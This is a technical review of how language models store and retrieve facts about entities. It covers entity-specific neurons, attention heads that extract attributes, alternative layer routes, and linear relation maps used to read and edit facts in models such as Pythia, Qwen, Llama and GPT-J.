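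Their other idea was that early layers scramble the summed name, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike, and later layers look up the scrambled version. The MLP layers do remove 60% to 70% of a name's additive structure, compared with 20% to 40% for layers with random weights. But a pure scramble would treat every name alike, and these layers produce larger outputs for known names than for made-up pairings. The sport is also partly readable before the scrambling is supposed to be finished. The team thinks a looser version of the idea may be partly true, but concedes that it would be very hard to refute.

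One neuron in layer 5 responds to baseball players. In about 89% of pairs of one baseball player and one other athlete, it is more active for the baseball player. Replacing its activation with its average value raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron also fires on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

A neuron like this one corresponds to an attribute that many people share. If many such neurons add facts about Jordan to his vector, one for basketball players and perhaps another for people connected with Chicago, then the facts can all be read from that vector even though no single step wrote them all. This arrangement alone would not make his league change when his sport does.

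### Neurons tied to one entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found evidence that language models have a neuron for each entity, an idea Google DeepMind's team had set aside as inefficient. The paper calls these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

To find them, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation against 399 generic prompts, so that *z* measures how unusual it is for that neuron. Then they scored each neuron *j* in each layer *ℓ* for stability over the prompts about one entity:

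$$S_{\ell j} = \frac{(\mathrm{mean}\; z_{\ell j})^2}{\mathrm{std}\; z_{\ell j} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name and about equally whatever the prompt asks. The architecture would guarantee this stability if the name came first, but in these prompts the attribute comes before the name. Because the score selects for stability, we can use it to find neurons whose response doesn't depend on the question, but not to estimate how typical they are.

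The 200 entities were popular ones, mostly from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, and included 48 people, 82 places and many films. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for every entity except "Power" and "Saw", which are ordinary words as well as titles.

To test whether the neurons matter, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron, in layer 2, by −3. Their measure of how much the model still recalled fell from 1.0 to 0.123 for Obama but stayed at 0.996 for Donald Trump. In similar tests, 131 of the 200 neurons produced forgetting that was specific to their entity without making the model break down. Multiplying by −3 goes further than switching the neuron off, because it subtracts three times the neuron's usual contribution. The test therefore shows that the direction this neuron writes is important for recalling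 Obama, but it is weaker evidence that the model would forget him if the neuron were missing.

The other test went the opposite way. The researchers took a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", with a literal X where the name should be, and set the vector at X to the average over entities. They then set a single neuron to

$$a = m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

where *m* is the neuron's value for an average entity, *v* its value when the name is present, and *α* the strength of the push. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five likeliest next tokens. With Obama's cell activated, the model should answer as if the question had named him. Over all the entities tested, the model got 63.3% of questions right with the correct cell, 1.8% with another entity's cell, and 1.8% with the average vector alone. One neuron was nearly always as good as several. On a stricter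 count by entity, 74 of the 131 passed with a single neuron and 75 with more than one allowed.

The 63.3% covers only the 109 of 262 questions that the model already answered correctly with the name in place. The average vector already marks X as an entity, so the neuron only has to specify which one. The researchers also picked the best *α* for each entity from values between 1 and 200, which they acknowledge is generous. At 200, the neuron is 200 times as far from its average as the real name would put it. There were only two questions for each entity, so the test can't show whether one neuron gives access to all of an entity's attributes.

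The evidence is mixed on whether the cells stand for entities or for words. Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron. So did "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts, which is hard to explain if the neuron detects a particular string. But in Yona and colleagues' full list of cells, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, as Japan does with the Empire of Japan. All four entries passed the forgetting test. These neurons could be responding to the last word of the name or to a loose idea of the place, and in either case something else must distinguish the football club from the city. New York and New York City, however, have separate neurons.

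The results depend heavily on the model. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so the cells survive that kind of training. Qwen3-8B showed the same concentration in early layers, with weaker effects. Outside the Qwen family, candidate neurons were generally spread more widely and deeper in the network, and few passed both tests:

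| Model | Cells that passed the forgetting test | Of these, entities with answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

OLMo matches Qwen's success rate in the last column, but suppressing OLMo's cells also harmed recall of other entities. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data may explain why Qwen stands out, though they did not test this.

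Michael Jordan's nine facts may not contradict this, even though a neuron that gives access to the entity ought to matter for all nine. Google DeepMind's team looked only at layers 2 to 6 of Pythia, while many of the cells in Qwen are in layers 0 and 1. The team also set neurons to their average, which is a much weaker intervention than reversing them. Or Pythia may not have such neurons. The evidence so far doesn't favour any one of these explanations.

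### Many routes to one attribute

Yona and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the network that matters for an entity. Hochman and colleagues asked how many layers have to process a name before the model can produce one attribute. Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". They ran 2,000 such prompts through both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

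One of their two interventions, "Lock", is the freezing test described earlier, which copies the vector at the name from one layer into every layer above it. By this test, the attribute is ready on average at layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

"Isolate" tests which layers below that point the model needed. It uses vectors from a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. To test layers 4 and 8, for example, it feeds Merkel's raw embedding directly into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8, while the layers in between get Gates's vectors at the name. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. The search starts at the embedding, jumps to the highest layer it can reach without changing the answer, and repeats from there. In the Merkel example, a jump to layer 5 gives "English", a jump to layer 4 keeps "German", and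 the next jump reaches layer 8.

The resulting routes had 5.9 steps on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A third of Llama's routes and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. So the models seldom retrieve an attribute in a single layer, and often don't need every layer in between.

Hochman and colleagues then extended the search past the layer where the attribute is normally ready. In 80.1% of Llama's cases and 82.7% of Qwen's, it found a different route to the same answer. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one route to the end of the other and still get the right answer. It is unclear whether the models use the alternatives in ordinary runs. Their depth depends partly on the method, since Llama's alternatives ended almost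 four layers deeper when the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own most recent vector in place of Gates's.

The researchers took Merkel's vector from the layer where the attribute is ready, put it in all the layers above, and left Gates's vectors in all the layers below. The model failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. Locking the same vector works by definition, and differs only in that the lower layers still hold Merkel's vectors. This bears on the idea of a single record, because it means that in about half the cases something the answer depends on leaves the name before the attribute is ready. The result is consistent with a separate test, in which attention had to carry information about the entity from at least one layer of the route to later tokens in 50.1% of Llama's normal routes and 63.8% of Qwen's.

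Gates's vectors might also cause some of the failures by adding misleading information. Giving Merkel's finished vector to every layer removes Gates's vectors, but Llama still failed in 37.0% of cases and Qwen in 62.7%. This test has its own flaw, because the lowest layers receive a kind of vector that they never normally process. The finished vector is certainly necessary, since replacing it with Gates's from that point upwards broke the answer more than 99% of the time in both models. But it isn't always enough, and for many facts the record seems to be spread over the name's vectors at several layers.

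Most of these prompts put the relation before the name. By the time the model reaches "Merkel", it has already processed "mother tongue", so a route may show how the layers fetch one requested attribute rather than how they build a general record of Merkel. The prompts that put the name first showed no strong difference, but there were few of them. The athlete study is better evidence for a record that doesn't depend on the question.

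### Reading the name back out

Hochman and colleagues looked for evidence that the layers along a route identify who a name refers to before retrieving the attribute. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a different prompt and has the model put it into words. Their prompt lists a few names, each with a description that begins by repeating the name, and ends in a placeholder for the vector. If the vector identifies Merkel, the model should write "Angela Merkel". The full name appeared from some layer of the route in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen.

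A trained prompt recovers much more from the vector. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained one extra vector per layer to make the model write out a name, given the vector from the name's last token. Without any other context, the best of their Pythia and Phi models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The same procedure reproduced only 9% of random three-token strings, so these vectors don't simply store whatever tokens came before. How often a name occurred in the training text mattered more than how many tokens it had.

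Phi-2's score rose from 64% to 93% when the model could also see the original sentence. This suggests that part of the spelling stays in the earlier tokens, where attention heads can copy it if needed. A vector could therefore represent Merkel, and lead to "German", without containing enough information to spell her name. The gap between a fixed prompt and a trained one is large, even allowing for the different models, so the low Patchscopes scores are only weak evidence that the models skip the step of identifying her.

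### One neuron and several routes

A single neuron could give access to an entity even if the model has several interchangeable routes to one attribute. If a neuron in layer 2 marks a name as Obama's, several later layers might be able to use that mark to produce facts about him, and some could do so when others are disabled. In the recovery test of Yona and colleagues, all the layers above the neuron ran as usual, so the neuron only had to start the process. The layer depths are also consistent with this account, since entity cells are in layers 0 to 5 and attributes are available at around layers 5 to 8.

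The alternative routes are harder to reconcile with this. They skip an average of 6.5 layers in total in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen, and they tend to bypass the early layers that the normal routes use, where a cell for Merkel would probably be. Meanwhile, those layers are processing Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", deeper layers must be able to work out the fact without the cell. An entity cell might then be the usual way to reach facts about an entity, but not the only one. Reversing the cell's output could do so much damage because it adds a misleading signal that reaches every route, whereas silencing the cell might leave another route available.

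Yona and colleagues found their clearest cells in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not test. In Llama 3.1 8B, where alternative routes are common, only 5 of 40 cells recovered any answers. Perhaps some models depend on a single route from a name to its entity and others have several. Suppressing an entity's cell in Qwen2.5-7B and then searching for other routes to its attributes would help to test this.

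## Which attention heads extract attributes

Facts stored at the end of a name are useful only if a later part of the model extracts the right one. Geva and colleagues counted how often attention layers did this in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but they didn't examine what else the heads extracted from the name or what the same heads did when the question changed. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda examined individual heads, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, the model from the athlete study. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten top-scoring tokens, and it was usually first.

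### Dividing the score among components

Researchers mainly use direct logit attribution to find these heads. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Heads and MLP layers only add to the running vector, and the unembedding step that turns this vector into logits is linear apart from a rescaling just before it. Each component therefore contributes a definite amount to the logit of "Italy", another to that of "Rome", and so on for the whole vocabulary.

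A head's contribution also splits up by the tokens it attends to:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k A_k\,(x_k W_{VO})\cdot u_w$$

Here *A_k* is the head's attention weight on token *k*, *x_k* is the vector at that token, *W_VO* is the head's fixed matrix, *u_w* is the unembedding vector for the candidate word *w*, and *σ* is the rescaling. The formula shows that a head raised the logit for "Italy" by 0.96 by attending to "The Colosseum" and by 0.30 by attending to "is in the country of".

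The method measures only direct contributions. If a later layer uses what a head writes to raise the score of "Italy", the method attributes that increase entirely to the later layer. The split by token can also mislead, because an earlier head may already have copied facts about the Colosseum to the word "country".

### Four contributions to "Italy"

For each relation, the three researchers averaged how much each head raised the right answer's score from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens. They called it a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's share was more than ten times the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. They concede that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary. MLP layers at the final token are a fourth source of the answer, alongside the three types of head.

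On the Colosseum prompt, subject heads raise the logits of words connected with the Colosseum. Head 2 in layer 17 (L17H2) mostly raises "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries, without particularly favouring the right one. With the Eiffel Tower as the subject, the strongest relation head raised "territory", "countries" and "England" more than "France", and the countries that relation heads favour hardly change from one subject to another. The MLP layers also raise countries in general without particularly favouring the right one, and those they raised most for the Eiffel Tower included Georgia, Zimbabwe and Haiti.

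Mixed heads do both jobs at once, as two of them show on the Colosseum prompt:

| Head | "Italy", from the subject | "Italy", from the relation | "Italy", total | "Rome", total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L23H22 | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 | 0.938 |
| L26H8 | 0.963 | 0.109 | 1.072 | 1.206 |

L26H8 on its own would produce "Rome", but together the two heads give Italy 2.33 and Rome 2.14. Relation heads and MLP layers also raise Italy's score because it is a country. The model's final ranking is Italy, Albania, Rome. Albania has nothing to do with the Colosseum, so it presumably ranks second because of the components that raise countries whatever the subject.

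The paper calls this pattern additive, meaning that several components each raise the right answer, they differ in what else they raise, and their sum is more reliable than any one of them. Its toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always gets 1.5, so "true" wins only when both circuits contribute. *InversionView* (2024) reports a similar pattern. It works out what a component encodes by finding other inputs that would give it nearly the same activation. For "LGA 775 is created by" (a processor socket made by Intel), some heads raise words connected with the product, such as chip, hardware and Intel, while others raise companies such as Apple, Nintendo and Intel.

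Over the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that lowered it. Although the MLP layers at the final token contributed the largest share, they raise the scores of dozens of other countries along with Italy's, so identifying the right country depends on information from the subject.

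Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda also removed each group's direct contribution and measured the prediction error. They left the group's effects on later layers in place, because those layers often compensate for a missing head. For questions about a landmark's country, the error rose by 250% without subject heads and by 710% without relation heads. For questions about an athlete's sport, it rose by 17% without subject heads and by 346% without mixed heads. Subject heads, which read almost only the subject, are therefore not essential for every relation, since mixed heads can read it too.

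### "Basketball" in a question about countries

Some attention heads, called subject heads, still raise the score of "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. The researchers call this misfiring. It is the most important result for fan-out, and the third test is based on it.

L22H17 is the clearest example. On prompts about Michael Jordan, it attends strongly to his name whether the question is about his sport, his country or his language. It extracts basketball and close associates such as "NBA", but never another sport. It also attends less to athletes who play other sports. Its selectivity therefore depends mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question.

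To test what other heads could extract, they took the vector at the end of a name and applied each head's matrix to it, as if the head attended to nothing else. From the vector at "Jordan", L22H17 gives basketball and NBA, L17H2 gives USA and Chicago, and L18H14, which helps with questions about professors' universities, gives Chicago and Illinois. This partly fills a gap left by the GPT-2 experiments, where each query asked for only one attribute. Different heads extract a sport, a league, a country and a city from a single vector, as the second and third tests require. However, the demonstration is small and covers only a few well-known subjects. Because each head was forced to attend only to the name, the results show what it can extract but not how much it normally does.

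Traces of unrequested facts also show up in the model's output. For "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the", the top answer is "NBA", but "United States" ranks seventh. For Tom Brady's sport, "quarterback" ranks fifth and the name of Gisele Bündchen, his wife at the time, ranks 35th. Some of these words might score highly because they are close in meaning to the right answer, but that explanation is less convincing for Bündchen's name.

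In Pythia 2.8B, the heads read out several of the subject's attributes every time, not just the one the question asks for. The question mainly raises the scores of one category of answer, and the model gets the right fact because only one word is both in that category and connected with the subject. The question does sometimes affect what the heads read. L17H2, for example, attends more to the subject's name when the prompt asks for a country or city. But the researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries.

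Adding up several shallow circuits may be easier for a network than running a chain of steps in which one component's output determines what the next looks for, though this is speculative. Raising the scores of a few wrong answers also does little harm, since converting scores to probabilities exaggerates the differences between them.

### Where the question redirects the reading

Larger and newer models seem to rely more on the question. In Pythia 6.9B, head L26H6 attends only to the relation, yet it promotes basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. It can do this because earlier heads copy facts about the athlete to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from those tokens to the name, L26H6 promoted the same sports for every athlete.

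In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts about facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They measured how attention to the last token of the name was divided among the heads in each layer. In every layer of every model, replacing the relation changed this division far more than replacing the year did.

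Using part of the data, they then picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the name depended most on the relation, and tested those heads on the remaining data. Removing only what these heads took from the name changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model. Removing as much from random heads in the same layers changed it in 8% to 12%.

In these models, then, much of the information that reaches the final token from the name comes through heads whose attention depends on the question. The models could also have always-on heads like L22H17, which Niwa and colleagues could have missed because they chose heads for their sensitivity to the relation and didn't count the rest. Their facts may require more selective reading than a country or a sport, since the correct club for Ronaldo depends on the date. Each of their prompts began with five worked examples of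 other questions, which could have set up the reading in advance. Still, always-on heads do part of the extraction in one model of 2.8 billion parameters, and I wouldn't expect them to do most of it in a current model.

The same study found another case in which separate effects add. The year affects the answer by two routes. It changes the vector at "Ronaldo", and the final token also attends to the year directly. Niwa and colleagues opened one route at a time and measured how much each raised the right club's score relative to a wrong one's. In three models, the sum of the two gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes open, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. The first route also limits what the first test shows, because the vector at a name can depend on a date that comes before it, just as it can depend on which Georgia a text is about.

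### Is adding up votes a bag of heuristics?

The additive account of factual recall closely resembles the heuristic account of arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons that each detect a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and promote the answers that fit it. An unordered combination of these rules explains most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic prompts. In factual recall, "promote countries if the prompt mentions a country" and "promote basketball if the name is Michael Jordan" could be similar rules.

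Some of the heads in Pythia 2.8B are unreliable. L17H17 is a subject head for countries, but from the vector at the end of "Michael Jordan" it gives Jordan and Nile, apparently because the surname is also the name of a country. L26H8 weakly gives Paris for the Taj Mahal. L21H9 is an important head for sport, but its top words across 10,000 other prompts include beer, guns and stocks as well as tennis, and for the Colosseum it gives "fight". The model still answers correctly because the output of other components outweighs these mistakes.

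The best argument that attribute extraction is more than a bag of heuristics is that several heads read the same vector. L22H17, L17H2 and L18H14 all read the vector at "Jordan", so replacing it should change all their outputs together, whereas the arithmetic neurons each respond to their own pattern in the numbers. This argument seems right for subject heads and for the part of mixed heads that reads the subject, but relation heads and MLP layers at the final token have much the same effect for every subject. The combination can therefore be a bag of heuristics even if many of the contributions come from one vector. Adding the contributions also doesn't make them consistent with one another, except where one head happens to raise both "basketball" and "NBA".

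Some recall also happens in ordered steps. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) reports that when a model lists several cities in a country, it first raises the scores of all the answers, then lowers the scores of those it has already given. The contributions still add up, but some are negative and depend on what the model has written so far.

### How specialised the heads are

L22H17 is unusually narrow. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for specialised heads in six models and found that single heads often implemented several relations, especially in smaller models. They did this without running the models, by building from each head's weights the kind of word-to-word table that Geva and colleagues had used. They counted a head as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the relation's known pairs, such as France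 and Paris, scored highly in the table.

These heads affect the model's answers. Switching off those with the highest scores for "country to capital" cut accuracy on that relation from 97% to 0%, while switching off random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 90%. The effect was less specific for grammar. Switching off the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives cut accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but also cut accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%. The experiments switched off up to 150 heads at once (250 in the largest model), so "specialised" describes a group here and not necessarily any one head in it.

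Popovič and Färber tested specialisation in the reverse direction, by trying to identify the relation from the heads' outputs. They gave four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, sentences with blanks to fill in, and recorded the heads' outputs just before the second name. They then trained a linear probe on five examples of each of five relations. When the heads' outputs were kept separate, the probe identified the relation in new sentences about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When it was given the whole attention vector at the same point, which mixes the heads together, it was right 75% to 87% of the time.

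When the probe could use only what the heads had taken from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. That is still well above chance, but it may not mean that the question changes what heads take from the subject, because the probe could predict the relation from the kind of subject alone. For example, if the first name is a star, the relation is more likely to be "constellation" than "spouse".

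The probe chose among 16 relations, and its results varied widely between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". It did better on relations for which it drew on fewer heads, and on those with fewer possible answers. Popovič and Färber stress that their head scores explain the probe's decisions, not the model's own computation, so the model may still easily answer questions about a relation that is hard to classify. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) gives another reason for caution about specialised heads, though it studied copying from the prompt rather than recall. Its searches targeted one relation at a time but kept finding many of the same heads.

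### Roles that change during training

These results all describe finished models, but Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed the heads of OLMo-7B through training, using 40 snapshots and the final model. For 160 facts in ten relations, they traced each predicted token back to the heads and MLP layers that had contributed noticeably to it. They gave each head a role according to where it contributed: throughout the sentences, mainly at names and answers, only at answers to one relation, or only at the answer to one fact. The categories of subject, relation and mixed heads are instead based on what a head reads.

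In the first snapshot, 113 of the 1,024 heads were active, including 94 general heads, 8 for a single relation, and 11 for a single fact. In the final model, 423 were active, including 233 general heads, 78 for a single relation, and 99 for a single fact. The model therefore started with mostly general heads and added more specialized ones later.

The narrow roles were also the least stable. From one snapshot to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role, compared with 48% for a head tied to one fact, and 29% of the fact-specific heads became inactive. Hakimi and colleagues also report that the last snapshot and the final model share only about a fifth of their fact-specific heads. The low overlap is less surprising given how much training separates the two, since the last snapshot comes after 838 billion tokens and the final model after 2.7 trillion. Some of the switching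 may also be noise, since a head near the cut-off for a role can cross it without changing much.

MLP layers changed less than attention heads. All 32 contributed throughout, mostly in a general role, though many shifted towards particular relations around the time accuracy passed 80%. This would be consistent with the layers that build the record settling early while the heads that read it keep changing. But the comparison is uneven, because the thousands of neurons in an MLP layer could change roles without the layer as a whole appearing to, and Hakimi and colleagues used a much higher threshold for MLP layers than for heads.

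The heads a model relies on can also change during training in tasks that don't involve recalling facts. In Pythia 1B, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), two heads in layer 15 carry almost all the information needed for grammatical agreement early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 is the most important. Such changes often continue after the model's behaviour has settled, so two checkpoints can give the same answers using different heads.

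## Relations as linear maps from one subject representation

Many attention heads help extract an attribute, and the ones a model relies on can change during training, but their combined effect may still be simple. Each head multiplies the vector at a name by a fixed matrix, and a sum of matrices is a matrix. If the heads attend to every musician's name in much the same way, the map from a musician's name to an instrument might be close to a single matrix. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, mostly on GPT-J, using one matrix and one offset for each relation. They call such a pair a linear relational embedding, or LRE, after a scheme for representing relations that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2001.

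### Getting the matrix out of the model

GPT-J continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let *s* be the subject representation at some layer, and let *o* be the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer, which the model converts into the word "trumpet". Everything in between is a function *F*, with *o = F(s)*. This function runs through many layers and is far from linear overall, but any smooth function is almost straight close to a given point. Its derivative there is a matrix *W*, which specifies how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Near a particular subject *s₀*,

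$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - Ws_0$$

A map computed from Miles Davis alone might work for few other musicians, so Hernandez and colleagues computed *W* and *b* for eight subjects and averaged the results. Each prompt began with the other seven facts as examples, so that GPT-J would answer with an instrument. Unlike a probe, the map is not trained on correct answers.

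The averaged matrix underestimates how much the output changes. To measure this, Hernandez and colleagues moved from one subject's vector to another's and compared the real change in the output with the change that *W* predicts. The real change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for countries' capitals. They attribute the gap to layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size before a layer reads them, and correct for it with a single number *β*:

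$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The GPT-J experiments used *β* = 2.25 for every relation. Averaged over relations, the map's top word matched the model's for 59% of subjects, compared with 43% at *β* = 1. At *β* = 0, where only the offset remains and every subject gets the same answer, the match rate was 17%.

Running the map backwards gives an edit. Suppose we want GPT-J to answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. We take the output vector *o′* that the model produces for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and work out which change to *s* would give *o′* in place of *o*:

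$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

We then patch *s* + Δ*s* into the model at "Davis" and run the remaining layers. The exact inverse works badly in practice because most directions in *s* barely affect *W*'s output, and inverting *W* turns these small effects into huge, noisy corrections. Hernandez and colleagues therefore kept only the directions that affect the output most, between 17 and 243 of GPT-J's 4,096, depending on the relation.

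### A toy version with four numbers

Suppose that a model's vectors contain only four numbers and that Michael Jordan's is (3, 1, 4, 0). One matrix turns this vector into scores for basketball and ice hockey, and another turns it into scores for the United States and Canada:

$$W_{sport} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{country} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

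With the offsets at zero and *β* at 1, the sport scores are (3, 1) and the country scores are (4, 0), so the answers are basketball and the United States. If Wayne Gretzky's vector is (1, 3, 0, 4), the same two matrices give ice hockey and Canada.

To turn Jordan into a hockey player, we change his sport scores from (3, 1) to Gretzky's (1, 3), a difference of (−2, 2). The smallest change to his vector that does this is (−2, 2, 0, 0), which makes it (1, 3, 4, 0). The sport matrix now gives ice hockey, and the country matrix still gives (4, 0), the United States. Copying Gretzky's whole vector would also have made Jordan Canadian.

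Real maps need not separate so cleanly. A model that has read about many American basketball players and Canadian hockey players might use sport as a clue to country:

$$W_{country} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Jordan's country scores would then be (5.5, 0.5) before the edit and (4.5, 1.5) after it, so the United States would still score higher than Canada, but by a smaller margin. If the third number in his vector had been 0.5 instead of 4, the edit to his sport would also have changed his country to Canada. Overlap can also be useful. A league matrix that used the first two numbers would change "NBA" to "NHL" along with the sport, whereas one that used a fifth and sixth number would leave "NBA" in place.

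### What the maps recover in GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts. Of these, 26 are factual, such as a company's headquarters, and the rest concern common sense, word forms and stereotypes. They kept only the facts that GPT-J completed correctly and repeated each measurement with 24 random draws of the eight examples. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top word is the same as the model's. It exceeded 60% for 48% of the relations, but varied enormously:

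| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
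| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Hernandez and colleagues also tried simpler maps, which did worse. They added a fixed vector to *s* without multiplying *s* by a matrix, applied the logit lens directly to *s*, and fitted a regression to the same eight examples. A map built on the name's raw embedding also scored low, which agrees with the evidence that the early layers add most attributes to a name. The original maps worked about as well when the researchers took *s* from a prompt that contained only the subject, not the relation. This is evidence that many relations meet the first of the six tests, whereas the athlete study gave such evidence only for sport.

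An edit counted as successful if it made the target the model's top answer. Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. For the relations that Hernandez and colleagues examined layer by layer, the edits worked about as well as replacing the subject's whole representation with the other subject's. Inserting the vector for the answer itself had different results, so the edit doesn't simply put "guitar" at the name's position for later attention heads to copy.

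Relations with faithful maps also tended to have successful edits, which is the best evidence that the maps describe something GPT-J uses. The correlation was 0.84 when each relation's layer and number of directions were chosen to make the edits work, and 0.74 when they were chosen for faithfulness. For most relations, edits succeeded more often than the map gave the right answer, probably because an edit only has to push *s* in roughly the right direction, and GPT-J then computes the answer itself. The success rate doesn't measure side effects, so an edit that made Miles Davis a guitarist would count as a success even if it also changed his birthplace.

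The maps stop working in later layers. When they were used to predict athletes' sports in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, faithfulness was good from about layer 7 to layer 17, then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a "mode switch", in which the vector at a name stops describing the entity and starts helping to predict the next word. They found no collapse when they removed the words between the name and the answer, leaving just a list such as "LeBron James basketball".

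A simpler explanation is that the matrix measures how much the answer depends on the vector at the name from a given layer upwards. Once the heads have copied the relevant information, later changes to that vector no longer affect the answer, so the derivative shrinks towards zero even if the attributes are still there. In the bare list, the model predicts the sport from the name's position, so the dependence persists. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) favours this explanation. It fitted maps to many examples instead of using derivatives, and in three models the attributes were easiest to read about 75% of the way through the layers, with only a slight dip at the end.

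Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to build the attribute lens, which applies one relation's map to any internal vector and lists the top words. They tested it on the text "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was an American senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton. The sport lens and the university lens both produced the right attribute from the same vectors, while the logit lens showed only candidates for the next word.

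The lens can recover a fact that the model has just misstated. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. From the vector at the last mention of "England", the lens ranked it first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. When prompts stated the falsehood once and then asked for an exact repetition, the lens was right 63% of the time, compared with 3% for the model. The false text didn't erase the stored fact, which fits the idea that the layers build the entity's representation mostly from its name.

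### What the matrix reads

A map that turns landmarks into countries could be specific to landmarks, or it could extract the country from anything that has one. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each of the 47 maps to the subjects of all the other relations. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but some worked nearly as well on the subjects of other relations.

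Christ and colleagues built a larger set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. Maps from landmarks, cities and ethnic groups to their countries largely worked for one another, as did maps for the antonyms of different parts of speech. The same groups of largely interchangeable maps appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are "property extractors" and do not encode specific relations.

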